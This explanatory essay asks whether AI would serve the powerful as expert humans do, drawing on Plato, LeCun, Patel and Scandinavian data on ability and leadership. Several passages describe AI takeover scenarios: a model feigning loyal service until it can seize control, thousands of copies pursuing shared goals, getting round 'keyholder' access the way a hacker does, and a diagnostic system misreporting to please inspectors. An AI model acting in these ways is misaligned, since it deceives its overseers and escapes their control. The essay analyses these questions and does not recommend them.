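# Intelligence as a hired input: why thinkers serve the powerful, and whether AI would

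## The observation that thinkers work for the powerful, and what it is taken to show about AI

People whose main asset is the quality of their thinking mostly work for somebody else. Scientists work for companies, universities and ministries, lawyers work for clients, and strategists work for generals and party leaders. The employer sets the aims, and usually became the employer for some reason other than being the best thinker. Expert thought is therefore a hired input that employers buy and use for their own ends, much as a firm buys electricity or a software service.

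Writers have remarked since antiquity that thinkers work for the powerful, and people have recently begun to cite this in debates over artificial intelligence. Many researchers expect AI systems to surpass people at most intellectual work, and some of them worry that such systems would end up in charge. One reply is that intelligence has not put the most intelligent people in charge, so it is not obvious why it would put machines in charge.

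Before examining that answer, this section defines four everyday words. Power is the ability to decide what other people do and how large resources are used. A transport minister who can move a railway from one valley to the next has power, whether or not she can design a bridge. Capital is owned assets, such as money, firms and machines, that can pay for work. The owners of a drug company may know no chemistry, but they pay the chemists and choose which compound goes to trial. Legitimacy is a widely shared belief that someone has the right to give orders. On the morning after the handover, a new mayor can instruct the police, but her predecessor no longer can, despite knowing the job far better. Force is the ability to compel by violence, usually through people who follow orders. A militia commander can collect tolls at a roadblock because his armed men will stop any driver who refuses.

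Capital, legitimacy and force are the usual sources of power, and all of them depend on how other people behave. Owners need courts that uphold their property rights, mayors need police officers who accept the election result, and commanders need soldiers who do not desert.

### The saying about rich men's doors

The best-known ancient version comes from Simonides, a Greek lyric poet who spent time at the court of Hiero, the ruler of Syracuse. Aristotle tells the story in a chapter of his *Rhetoric* on the character of the wealthy. Hiero's wife asked Simonides whether it was better to grow rich or wise. He said rich, because he saw the wise spending their days at rich men's doors.

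Aristotle tells this while criticizing the rich. He has just said that they measure everything by money and imagine it can buy anything, a delusion he finds natural in men whom so many others come to for money. He sums up the type as "a prosperous fool". So the people waiting at a rich man's door are evidence that he has money, and he is wrong to treat them as evidence of his own worth.

Plato had attacked the saying some decades earlier, in Book VI of the *Republic*. In Paul Shorey's translation (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), he calls its author a liar. He imagines a ship whose sailors have taken over and dismiss the one real navigator as a babbler and star-gazer. He says it is not natural for the pilot to beg the sailors to let him rule them, or for wise men to go to the doors of the rich. Just as a sick man, rich or poor, goes to the doctor's door, people who need a government should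 go to whoever knows how to govern.

Plato accepts what Simonides observed. He says it would be far more surprising if cities did honour philosophers, and he blames philosophers' uselessness on the people who do not know how to use them. But he disputes that this is how things should be. His example of the doctor supports his case less than he wants, since a patient who walks to the doctor's door still decides whether to take the medicine.

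### LeCun's staff and Patel's physicists

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the observation to AI in a 2023 social media post. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reported that he had no doubt AI systems would one day exceed human intelligence in every domain. But he denied that people would lose control as a result, because he thought the debate over existential risk confuses intelligence with dominance.

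LeCun gave two reasons. First, politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, but the leaders still make the decisions, and most of the staff don't want to take their place. Second, the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it because they live in hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but solitary, do not. Engineers can therefore build intelligent AI without that wish, and LeCun said they would make it resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

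LeCun went further in other posts, saying that AI assistants would have "hardwired drives to submit" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*). Some readers objected to the talk of hardwired submission in humans because it reminded them of old defences of slavery. LeCun answered that the existence of hierarchies does not make any particular hierarchy natural. The claim about AI does not depend on this dispute about people, because a designer could in principle build a submissive machine whatever the truth about human nature.

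LeCun has continued to make this comparison. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he said that people would be the boss of future AI systems, including superintelligent ones, as Shibu (2025) reported in *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*. He gives a fuller version in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. There he describes AI as a staff of diligent research assistants who may be better than the scientist at solving individual problems, while the scientist still chooses what they work on. He expects that, for a long time, the relationship will resemble the one between a doctoral adviser and a student, except that the student is trained to eventually become independent.

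He gives the exception too little attention. Much skilled service among humans is a stage in a career, as when students become advisers and junior lawyers become partners. Because many human assistants eventually leave or take over, the human pattern cannot be a reason to expect AI to remain an assistant permanently.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (16 May 2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, came to the observation after someone asked him what intelligence was. He answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes in the essay that he had defined intelligence as power, and that his definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

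The alternative is to define intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts. By that definition, the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes, and he guesses, without giving figures, that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of ability than with height.

His explanation is that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this, because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Go players, for instance, don't have to win other people's support before they can act on their strategy.

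### The argument in steps

Put together, these remarks supply the parts of an argument that has a simple form:

1. Among humans, able thinkers mostly serve people who hold capital, legitimacy or force.
2. AI will stand to people as able staff stand to a leader.
3. So AI will serve people, however able it becomes.

Hardly anyone defends the whole argument. Simonides offers the first step, and Plato accepts it as a description but denies that it is right. Patel defends and explains the first step but does not go on to the third. He says outright that AI can seek power and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He claims that developers now make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and that this sort of ability is not strongly correlated with power. He also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways. That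 is a slower threat than a single scheming machine, but it limits how reassuring the essay is, and Patel does not say who would own or direct the firms.

LeCun argues for the second step and the conclusion. He uses the first step to illustrate that a less intelligent party can direct a more intelligent one. That seems right, and it refutes anyone who thinks greater intelligence necessarily leads to command. But showing that this can happen does not show that it will happen with AI. When LeCun says that engineers *will* design AI to be like a staff member who does not want the top job, he is stating a plan. The good behaviour of human staff is not evidence that the plan will succeed, because nobody designed them.

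### Replies to the first two steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accept that nerds do not run the world. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they answer that by intelligence they mean what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. Charisma, they write, "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". It comes from the brain, as do engineering talent, a soldier's aim and the ability to move a crowd with a speech, and they argue that an AI with what distinguishes human brains from mouse brains would have all of these abilities.

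The reply is that a president and a presidential adviser have nearly the same brain, so comparing them shows how much small differences in one kind of ability matter when everything else is close to equal. It shows little about very large differences in all kinds of ability at once. Humans dominate mice because of differences that large, not because mice lack legitimacy.

Still, the reply does not refute all of Patel's case. He already grants that a machine could have political skill, so on that point the two sides differ only over whether such skill comes with skill at coding and science. Neither essay offers a measurement that would settle this. Legitimacy consists of what other people believe about who may give orders, so it is not in the leader's brain as charisma is. The most gifted speaker in a country cannot command its army without an office. Humans never needed mice to accept their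 orders, so an AI system that needed people to run its power stations would be in a different position from ours with mice, at least for as long as it needed them.

Adam Elkus makes a related point in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). In stories of AI takeover, he says, human plans meet what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many ways the world obstructs a plan, but the machine's plans do not. A machine without a body would have to work through human accomplices, who are hard to predict and quick to cheat. Uber and Lyft drivers, for instance, banded together to trick the companies' pricing software into raising fares. Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. It makes them harder to carry out, but he does not try to estimate how much harder, and the added difficulty presumably shrinks as the machine gets better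 at predicting people.

One person may also be the wrong unit to consider. Patel observes that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. One reader of Patel's essay used similar reasoning against him. A developer can run an AI model as thousands of nearly identical copies, and if those copies share goals, they may resemble a highly capable community more than an underpaid inventor. On that view, the first step is true of individual thinkers but provides little evidence about AI. The objection depends on the copies working towards a common end, which copying alone does not guarantee.

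Against the second step, critics of LeCun have a shorter answer: dictators often start out as somebody's staff. Stalin, Patel's own example of extreme power, held an administrative post in the party while Lenin still led the government. A subordinate who means to take over has every reason to be useful in the meantime, because a useful subordinate receives trust, and with it more decisions to make. Years of good service therefore fit both the loyal assistant and the patient one. (Whether AI systems have in fact stayed obedient is something that only tests of those systems can show.)

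Most staff are plainly not like this, and LeCun said only that most of them do not want the leader's job. But the exceptions matter more with AI. An ambitious aide is one person among thousands, and the rest of the staff can stop him, whereas a flaw in the aims of a widely used AI model would be present in every copy.

How far the observation about human staff applies to AI depends on why the staff serve. Some need the salary. Others know that their employer could quickly replace them, or that a court would punish them for stealing from the firm. Many have no following of their own, and quite a few would hate the leader's job. An AI system doesn't need a salary, so that reason doesn't apply unless something takes its place. The lack of a following may hold more firmly for AI than for any human adviser, since hardly anyone now thinks an AI system has the right to give orders. Whether an AI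 system would want the leader's job depends on its training, and LeCun assumes in his comparison that it would not, which is what he needs to show.

### The right to command and the fact of obedience

LeCun's word "boss" covers both who has the right to command an AI system and whether the system does what that person wants. The second is a matter of alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims match those of the people it should serve. Someone can have the right to command a system that doesn't do what they want, or control a system they have no right to command. A hospital that pays for a diagnostic system still has the right to direct it even if the system has learned to write reports that please inspectors and miss tumours. A thief who copies an AI model has no such right, but the model may obey the thief perfectly.

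Patel's account of power is mostly about the right to command. People get that authority through offices and elections, and an AI system does not gain an office by becoming more intelligent. LeCun's argument about drives is about obedience. Either claim can be correct without lending much support to the other. Even if no one ever gave an AI system authority, some systems could still fail to do what their owners want.

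The question of right also includes which people would be in charge, which the word "we" tends to hide. LeCun told his audience in 2025 that *we* would be the boss, and in Shibu's account he expected every person to have a team of superintelligent AI behind them. But Simonides saw the wise at the doors of the rich, not at everybody's. If AI follows the pattern of human experts, it will work for those who can pay for it or have the authority to direct it. These may be a small number of firms and governments, in which case humans would still be in charge of AI but most people would have no share in that control.

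The best human evidence on obedience in these sources is less favorable to LeCun than the picture of the contented adviser. Elkus uses Putin's planning for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to show that cleverness does not get people to do what you want, but Putin was the employer in that story. He had an unquestioned right to command his spies and officers, yet they could mislead him without wanting his job. According to Elkus, they passed up the chain what he wanted to hear, so he went to war with badly wrong beliefs about whether Ukrainians would fight.

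Plato described the same failure in teachers who work for pay. He compared them to the keeper of a large, powerful animal who has learned which sounds soothe it and which enrage it, and calls this knowledge wisdom. The keeper names whatever pleases the animal good and whatever annoys it bad, without knowing which of its desires really are good or bad. He serves the animal attentively but teaches it only what it already believes.

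A leader can guard against this by checking the work, but checking gets harder as the staff get better, and the methods that bring out the best work tend to involve less of it. LeCun says that laboratory managers who direct their scientists too closely will get only the results they expected, so a manager who wants breakthroughs should hire the best people, give them "a very long leash" and get out of their way. That policy relies on motives that human scientists already have, such as curiosity, professional pride and the fear of being caught in a fraud. A developer would have to build equivalents into an AI system before giving it the same freedom.

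## Why the ablest thinkers rarely hold the top positions

Patel guessed that extreme power correlates with intelligence even less than with height, but he gave no figures. Records from Sweden and Finland allow a partial check. For decades both countries conscripted most of their young men and tested their reasoning before almost any of them had a career. Economists and sociologists have since matched those scores to tax and company registers to see how the men who later became rich or powerful had scored.

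They report scores in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people differ. About two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. IQ scales set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, so a man one standard deviation above average has an IQ of 115.

### Executives, politicians and top earners

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), used the intelligence test scores of 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (assets of at least 10 billion kronor, or $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 percent of the population, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than a fifth of the large-company heads were in the top 5 percent, and on average they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers.

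They stood out more for their temperament. An army psychologist had interviewed each conscript and rated him on traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median large-company head scored higher on that rating than 92 percent of the population. He was also taller than 74 percent of it. When Adams and her co-authors estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive, they gave the interview rating a weight of 58 percent, the reasoning test 31 percent and height 12 percent. So Patel's guess about height is wrong for Swedish executives, though this finding may not apply to leaders of the Soviet Union.

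Even when all three traits were combined, more than 60,000 men scored better than the median large-company head. Some of them presumably never wanted the job and went into medicine or research. But about 18,000 of them were working as managers, more than a hundred for every large-company head, so lack of interest cannot be the whole explanation. The traits also explain little of the difference in pay. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after the researchers controlled for all three traits.

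Politicians look similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the records of everyone who stood for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, over 200,000 people, to the same army tests. Male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and male members of parliament 0.84, or roughly IQ 110 and 113. They also outscored their own brothers, so family background doesn't account for most of the gap. These results contradict some economic models, which predict that politics will attract less able people because they give up less income by entering it.

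Doctors, though, had the highest reasoning scores of any group in the comparison. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but had some of the lowest leadership ratings. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that academics are clever but lack leadership. That may be right, but the ratings came from psychologists picking future officers. They may have favored the same manner that party members and company boards do, and if so, the rating partly measures whether someone looks like a leader.

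Findings on the ability of the very highest earners differ between countries. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. According to a passage quoted by Wash Park Prophet (2023), the men took the ability test between 1971 and 1999, and the researchers followed each man's earnings for eleven years around the age of 40. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

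Keuschnigg and colleagues explain this by family advantages and luck. They draw on a simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes. Each simulated person has a skill level, usually middling and rarely extreme, and attempts a task repeatedly. Each success makes the next more likely. A lucky start helps the moderately skilled far more than the most skilled, who succeed nearly every time anyway. Moderately skilled people are so common that the lucky ones outnumber the most skilled among the top scorers.

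The plateau may be peculiar to the Swedish data. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts. His curve looked almost identical to the Swedish one below the top tenth of earners, but above that point it kept rising and grew steeper. Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then found the same shape in Finland and Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024). Almost none of the top earners had very low scores, while some men with high scores earned very little.

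Terviö suggests that the two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test, but he admits that the difference still puzzles him. It is even more puzzling because the Adams study found that the three traits rose fairly steadily with pay among Swedish chief executives.

The disagreement matters less than it seems for the question of who holds the top positions. In all three countries the top 1 percent of earners averaged very roughly one standard deviation above the middle. That average falls within the cleverest fifth or so of men, well short of the cleverest thousandth. But the evidence covers only men in three rich and fairly equal countries. The Swedish test also gives its highest mark to the best 4 percent, so it cannot distinguish a very bright conscript from a prodigy.

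### A worked example with a correlation of 0.4

In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007), the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that had tested people's intelligence and recorded their education, occupation and income years later. He concluded that intelligence predicts success well, though not overwhelmingly better than parents' social position or school grades do. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities go together. At 0 they are unrelated, and at 1 each determines the other exactly. Among the Swedish men studied by Dal Bó and colleagues, the reasoning score had a correlation of 0.51 with years of schooling and 0.34 with the leadership rating. Its correlation with earning power was only 0.17, but that measure already adjusts for differences in education and type of work.

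Nobody has a good measure of power in general, so its correlation with ability is unknown. Suppose the correlation is 0.4, which seems reasonable and perhaps generous, and that both power and ability follow a bell curve. Then people a given number of standard deviations above average in power will be, on average, 0.4 times as many standard deviations above average in ability.

The most powerful 1 in 10,000 people average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean in power. With a correlation of 0.4 between power and IQ, they average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean in IQ, which is an IQ of about 124. The ablest 1 in 10,000 have an average IQ of about 159.

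In a country of ten million adults, each of these groups would have 1,000 people, and only about ten people would be in both. Ability still helps a great deal in this example. If it made no difference, the expected overlap would be a tenth of a person, so the ablest people are about a hundred times more likely to be among the most powerful than they would be by chance. But 990 of the 1,000 ablest people are not among the most powerful. This is mostly because there are so few very able people. Far more people have an IQ of 120 than of 159, and a few of the people with an IQ of 120 will also have unusual ambition, useful parents and good luck.

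If the correlation were 0.2, the powerful would average an IQ of 112. If it were 0.7, they would average 142, still well below the ablest. As a rough check, the median head of a large Swedish company earns more than 99.9 percent of the population and scores higher than 83 percent of it on intelligence tests, which is about what a correlation of 0.3 would predict.

Real power doesn't follow a bell curve, since a president has vastly more of it than a town clerk. This isn't a serious problem for the calculation, which needs only people's ranks, because ranks can be placed on any curve. It matters more whether the link between ability and power is as strong at the extremes as in the middle. If the Swedish plateau is real, the link is weaker at the top in Sweden.

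Most clever people can end up working for someone less clever without anyone keeping them down. This is to be expected whenever getting a position depends on other things as well as ability.

### What the example shows about minds outside the human range

The example gives much less guidance about a machine that is far abler than any person.

An IQ score is a rank among people converted into a number, so nobody knows what an IQ of 250 would mean. If the scale is extended anyway, a mind ten standard deviations above average in ability would have an expected power four standard deviations above average, a level that about 1 in 30,000 people reach. Roughly a quarter of a million living people would have more power. This estimate assumes that each extra step in ability adds the same amount of power at every level, which no human data can confirm. A mind that could invent new weapons or copy itself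 might gain far more from each step.

The correlation between intelligence and position would also be stronger across a wider range of minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with mice suggests. Among the staff of one physics department, intelligence may be a poor predictor of who becomes head. If a class of eight-year-olds joined the group, it would predict the outcome much better, even though the job hadn't changed.

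The calculation, however, gives our very able mind average luck in everything except ability. A person of average luck has a bank account, a vote and the legal right to own a house. An AI system starts without any of these, so its other advantages could be far below the human average. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on a forum for people interested in rationality and AI, calls what it would be missing "keyholder" power. Rich people are powerful because banks and companies respond to their passwords and signatures, and these keys work however clever or stupid their owner is.

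The essay's author thinks a sufficiently superior intelligence could probably get round these obstacles, as a hacker gets into a system without a password, but cannot think of an individual human who has done it on anything like that scale. The human takeover from chimpanzees is a weaker precedent than it looks, because chimpanzees had no bank accounts or armies to protect them. The author also suspects that people's experience distorts their judgement of how much keys matter. Heads of government, who have spent their lives around keys, may overrate them, while self-taught outsiders may underrate them.

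### Capital pays for the time before results arrive

The first resource thinkers need is money. A chemist with a promising molecule needs someone to pay in advance for a laboratory, assistants and several years of trials before anyone will buy the drug, and most such molecules fail.

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why innovators so often lose out to imitators and suppliers. Much of his answer was that an invention is worth little without what he called complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. In one of his examples, the British company EMI developed the CT scanner, but hospitals needed training and maintenance that EMI was poorly placed to supply. General Electric, which already had a large business selling medical equipment, overtook EMI within a few years. EMI lacked the right assets even though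 it was a substantial company, and a lone inventor would usually have none of them.

A factory owner can hire thinkers much more easily than a thinker can acquire a factory. The owner can hire one chemist, see how she does and then hire another, but a chemist can't buy a drug factory in parts, because half of one is useless. The owner can also back twenty chemists and profit even if only one succeeds, while each chemist has only one career. Banks add to the owner's advantage because they lend against buildings, which they can sell if the borrower defaults, but not against the borrower's intelligence.

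Wealth also grows from wealth. Someone with $10 million who earns an ordinary 5 percent makes $500,000 a year. A brilliant investor who starts with $10,000 and doubles it every year won't make that much in a year until the seventh.

Some thinkers do reach the top, usually by persuading investors to back them in return for part of the company. Ownership can also put people in charge who might not have won the job in an open contest. Adams and her co-authors found that founders and heirs running Swedish family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower on the reasoning test than heads of firms with no controlling family. Firm size may explain part of the gap, but a similar pattern remained after they controlled for it. The founders may have had other strengths, such as contacts or nerve, and the heirs had the advantage of being born into the owning family.

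### Legitimacy makes many people obey one person

Money doesn't explain why a whole country obeys a finance minister who owns less than the bankers she regulates. She has legitimacy instead.

The German sociologist Max Weber sorted legitimacy into three types in *Economy and Society* (1922). People may obey out of custom, as subjects obey a king's eldest son when he inherits the throne. They may believe that a leader has extraordinary personal gifts, as followers of a prophet do. Or they may accept a system of rules and obey whoever holds office under it. Intelligence can help with any of these, for example by making a leader seem extraordinary or helping a candidate win an election. But it doesn't determine who inherits a throne, and even the best economist in the country has to be elected or appointed to become finance minister.

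Legitimacy is hard for a clever outsider to acquire because it depends on agreement. A country can use a thousand good economists at once, but if two people claim to be finance minister, tax officials won't know whose orders to follow. Each official therefore obeys the person he expects everyone else to obey. A rival with a better budget has to convince people that it is better and also that everyone else is about to change sides, and the second is usually much harder.

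In Sweden, the ordinary route to parliament is long. Dal Bó and colleagues explain that anyone who wants a seat must join a party or found one. The parties rank the candidates on their lists. Voters have been able to mark a preferred candidate since 1998, but only a handful of politicians lower on the list have won seats that way. Of the members elected in 2010, 72 percent had previously won a municipal council seat for the same party. Most council members do the work in their spare time, for a small payment per meeting. Someone who cares mainly about science has little reason to spend her evenings at party meetings, because that leaves her less time for science.

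A minister can get scientific advice with a phone call. The scientist doesn't need the public to recognize her authority, because the minister signs the order. She only needs the minister's trust, and if she loses it, the minister can call another scientist. Similarly, Weber noticed that bureaucracies fill their ranks with trained officials, but the person at the top, a monarch or an elected president, usually got there some other way.

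The essay on keyholder power suggests that the cleverest people might also fail to get elected because voters can more easily check on a leader with simple, well-known principles than on a brilliant schemer. This is plausible, but the essay gives no evidence for it. The Swedish results count against any strong version of the idea, because voters there chose people who scored above average, and the scores rose with the importance of the office.

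### Force depends on what soldiers expect of each other

A dictator's soldiers could overthrow him in an afternoon if they all decided to.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup is best understood as a coordination problem. Most officers care about who governs, but they care more about not fighting their colleagues or ending up on the losing side.

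If ten garrison commanders all want to be on the winning side, each will do what he expects the others to do. The government survives if they all expect loyalty, and falls if they all expect the others to join the rebels. The soldiers, weapons and grievances can be the same in both cases.

That is why plotters have so often rushed to the radio station. An announcement that the army has taken control may be false when it is broadcast, but if enough commanders believe it, it will be true by the end of the day. Singh also found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, which fits his argument, since an announcement by a general is easier to believe.

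A ruler who already commands soldiers can hire a strategist for a salary, but the strategist cannot get an army the same way. Even if his plan is excellent, a garrison commander who has never heard of him has no reason to think the other commanders will follow it. The strategist could offer money, but he would need capital, and each commander would still wonder whether the others had accepted.

Cleverness can still help. Expectations can change in an hour, and a well-timed lie can change them, so force is probably the source of power where one brilliant move can achieve the most. It is also the one where failure is most dangerous. A chemist whose company fails can get another job, but officers who lead a failed coup may be shot, so sensible people with good careers have little reason to try.

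### Garett Jones on individuals and nations

Although ability does little to put people in charge, the economist Garett Jones thinks it matters enormously, mostly to people other than those who have it. His book *Hive Mind* (2015) is subtitled *How Your Nation's IQ Matters So Much More Than Your Own*.

Jones observes that people with higher test scores earn somewhat more than others in their country, but that the same difference in average scores between countries goes with an income gap several times larger. If a person's ability benefited only that person, the two relationships should be about equally strong. Jones infers that most of the benefit spills over to others.

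He suggests several ways this could happen. People who do well on tests tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machines that other people use. They also cooperate more in experiments where the same players meet repeatedly, and they may make better-informed voters. One careless worker can ruin some products, such as aircraft engines, so a skilled worker is worth more when her colleagues are skilled too. In each case an able person makes others better off without gaining control over them.

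The national data are the weak point. Much of this research relies on tables of national IQ that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen compiled. Critics have found that many of the figures come from small, unrepresentative samples, particularly in Africa. Where Lynn and Vanhanen had no test results for a country, they estimated its score from those of its neighbours. Tests designed in rich countries may also measure how used people are to sitting tests.

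Jones's partial answer is that international school exams, which use much larger and better samples, rank countries in a similar order. But rich countries spend more on schools, food and medicine, all of which raise scores, so some of the relationship must come from wealth raising ability. Jones accepts that scores can rise in this way. Other things, such as wars and bad government, affect both wealth and scores. China became many times richer after its economic reforms of 1978, far too quickly for a change in its people's abilities to be the main cause.

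The claim about individuals is therefore better supported than the claim about nations. It rests on tax records and test scores for hundreds of thousands of men, while the size of the national effect is uncertain and could be much smaller than Jones thinks. But the idea of spillovers doesn't depend on his tables. The people who worked out how to make drinking water safe saved millions of lives, and hardly any of the people they saved paid them or took orders from them.

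## How the gain is divided between a thinker and an employer

Engineers are collectively indispensable to a city's water supply, but the water company can replace any one of them. When an engineer asks for a raise, the company compares her demand with the cost of hiring someone else. The value of clean water to the city hardly affects that decision, because the water will keep running whether she stays or not.

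A thinker's pay depends less on how valuable thinking is than on how much the employer would lose if that particular thinker left.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to quantify this in the early 1950s. He imagined the parties to a joint project arriving one at a time, in random order. Each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds to what those already there could produce. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, each counted equally. In symbols, if v(S) is what a group S can earn by itself, and P is the group that arrived before party i, then i's value is the average of v(P and i) − v(P). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley 1967) applies the method to landlords, peasants and traders.

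In a simple example, an owner has a laboratory, and some equally good thinkers could work in it. The owner and one thinker together produce 100, and adding more thinkers doesn't increase that. Neither the owner alone nor the thinkers without the laboratory can produce anything.

One thinker and one employer can arrive in only two orders. Whoever arrives second completes the project and gets credit for the whole 100. Each comes second in one of the two orders, so each has a value of 50.

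With nine thinkers there are ten parties. The owner adds 100 unless she arrives first, which happens one time in ten, so her value is 90. A thinker adds 100 only if the owner arrives first and he arrives second. The chance of that is 1/10 times 1/9, or 1 in 90, so his value is about 1.1. With n thinkers, the owner gets 100n/(n+1) and each thinker gets 100/(n(n+1)).

Each of the nine is as skilled as the lone thinker who got 50, and the owner still can't produce anything without them, but they get only 10 in total. If they agree to bargain as one, there are again two parties and the split returns to 50 and 50. Each thinker then gets about 5.6, five times as much as before.

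The split reverses if two rival owners each have a laboratory and there is only one thinker. The thinker adds 100 unless he arrives first, so he gets about 67 and each owner gets about 17. Shapley's method treats capital and skill alike, so owners do well under it only when there are fewer of them than of the people they hire.

The owner's 90 also depends on one thinker being enough. In *Ownership and the Production Function*, Shapley and Shubik (1967) studied a capitalist and landless peasants, and Shapley's own paper gives a rule for a similar case. The landlord's value is the average of what the land would yield with no workers, with one, with two and so on up to the full number. For the laboratory, the result depends heavily on how much the thinkers need each other.

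| What the nine thinkers contribute | Owner | Each thinker | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can produce the whole 100 | 90 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Each adds an equal part of the 100 | 50 | 5.6 | 50 |
| Nothing works unless all nine take part | 10 | 10 | 90 |

Bargaining together helps the thinkers only in the first case. It makes no difference in the second, and in the third it would cut their total from 90 to 50, because nine people who can each stop the project can get better terms than a single union that can stop it once. A team of specialists with no substitutes may therefore do better by negotiating separately, while a hundred similar programmers would do better together.

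### Where real bargaining differs

The 1.1 in the example is a share of the gain, not a salary. Real thinkers also have an outside option, which is what they would get if they left. If each of the nine could earn 30 elsewhere, the laboratory would have to beat that, and the gain left to divide would be 70. Each thinker would get 30 plus one-ninetieth of 70, or about 30.8. Almost all of an easily replaced thinker's pay therefore comes from what other employers would offer, so a very productive employer would pay him nearly the same as a mediocre one.

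In a perfectly competitive market he would do slightly worse, because the nine would underbid each other until whoever got the job earned no more than 30. Shapley's method gives the crowded side a little more because it takes account of what its members could do if they combined. He describes one such tactic for a market where one side has just one extra member. Suppose six chemists face five laboratories, and each laboratory needs one chemist to produce 100. On Shapley's figures, a chemist's value is about 31 when all six are available. If two stay at home, chemists become scarcer than laboratories, and the remaining four get about 63 each. If they share this equally with the two at home, all six get about 42. Total output falls from 500 to 400, but every chemist is better off.

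Such tactics are fragile. If nine thinkers form a union and one equally good thinker stays outside it, the owner can play the two off against each other. The union's share then falls from 50 to about 17, no more than the outsider gets.

Shapley also assumes that carrying out a threat does little harm to the person who makes it. This is often false, usually for the thinker. An owner with savings can leave a laboratory idle for a year more easily than a chemist with a mortgage can go a year without pay. Another assumption is that the parties can pay each other and that money is worth the same to everyone. But a poor chemist may accept a bad offer today because he needs the money more than the owner does.

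Shapley's method treats all orders as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that everyone negotiates equally well. It also assumes that the parties always reach an agreement and waste nothing on the way, though real parties sometimes walk out, sue each other or lie about their other offers. According to a VoxEU article on the economist Oliver Hart, economists have no perfect model of bargaining, and Hart tends to use methods such as Shapley's. The exact numbers are therefore less reliable than the general pattern that people get less when someone else could take their place.

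### What owners own, and what they can't

In the example, the owner gets 90 because nobody can use the laboratory without her. Economists who study the property-rights theory of the firm ask what ownership consists of and why it has this effect.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A laboratory can agree on a chemist's salary and hours in advance, but it can't list what should happen to every instrument in every situation. Grossman and Hart define ownership of an asset as holding the residual control rights over it, which are the rights to decide every use that no contract or law has settled. When one party buys these rights, the other loses them, so a change of owner has costs as well as benefits.

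*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership of an asset as a single right, the right to keep others away from it, and uses this to explain an employer's power over an employee. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had earlier pointed out that an employer can't force an employee to do anything and can only fire her, much as a customer can "fire" a grocer by shopping elsewhere. Hart and Moore reply that the consequences differ. A grocer who loses a customer still has the shop, but a manager fired by the shop's owner loses the place where her skills are useful, so she has more reason to please the owner than the customer.

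Their main example is set on a yacht. A chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. His new skill would be useless anywhere else. The yacht also needs a skipper, but plenty of other skippers could do the job.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need agreement from both the skipper and the tycoon. Hart and Moore assume that the three would split the 240 equally, which gives the chef 80. That doesn't cover his costs, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement and gets half, or 120, which makes the training worthwhile. The same is true if the chef owns it.

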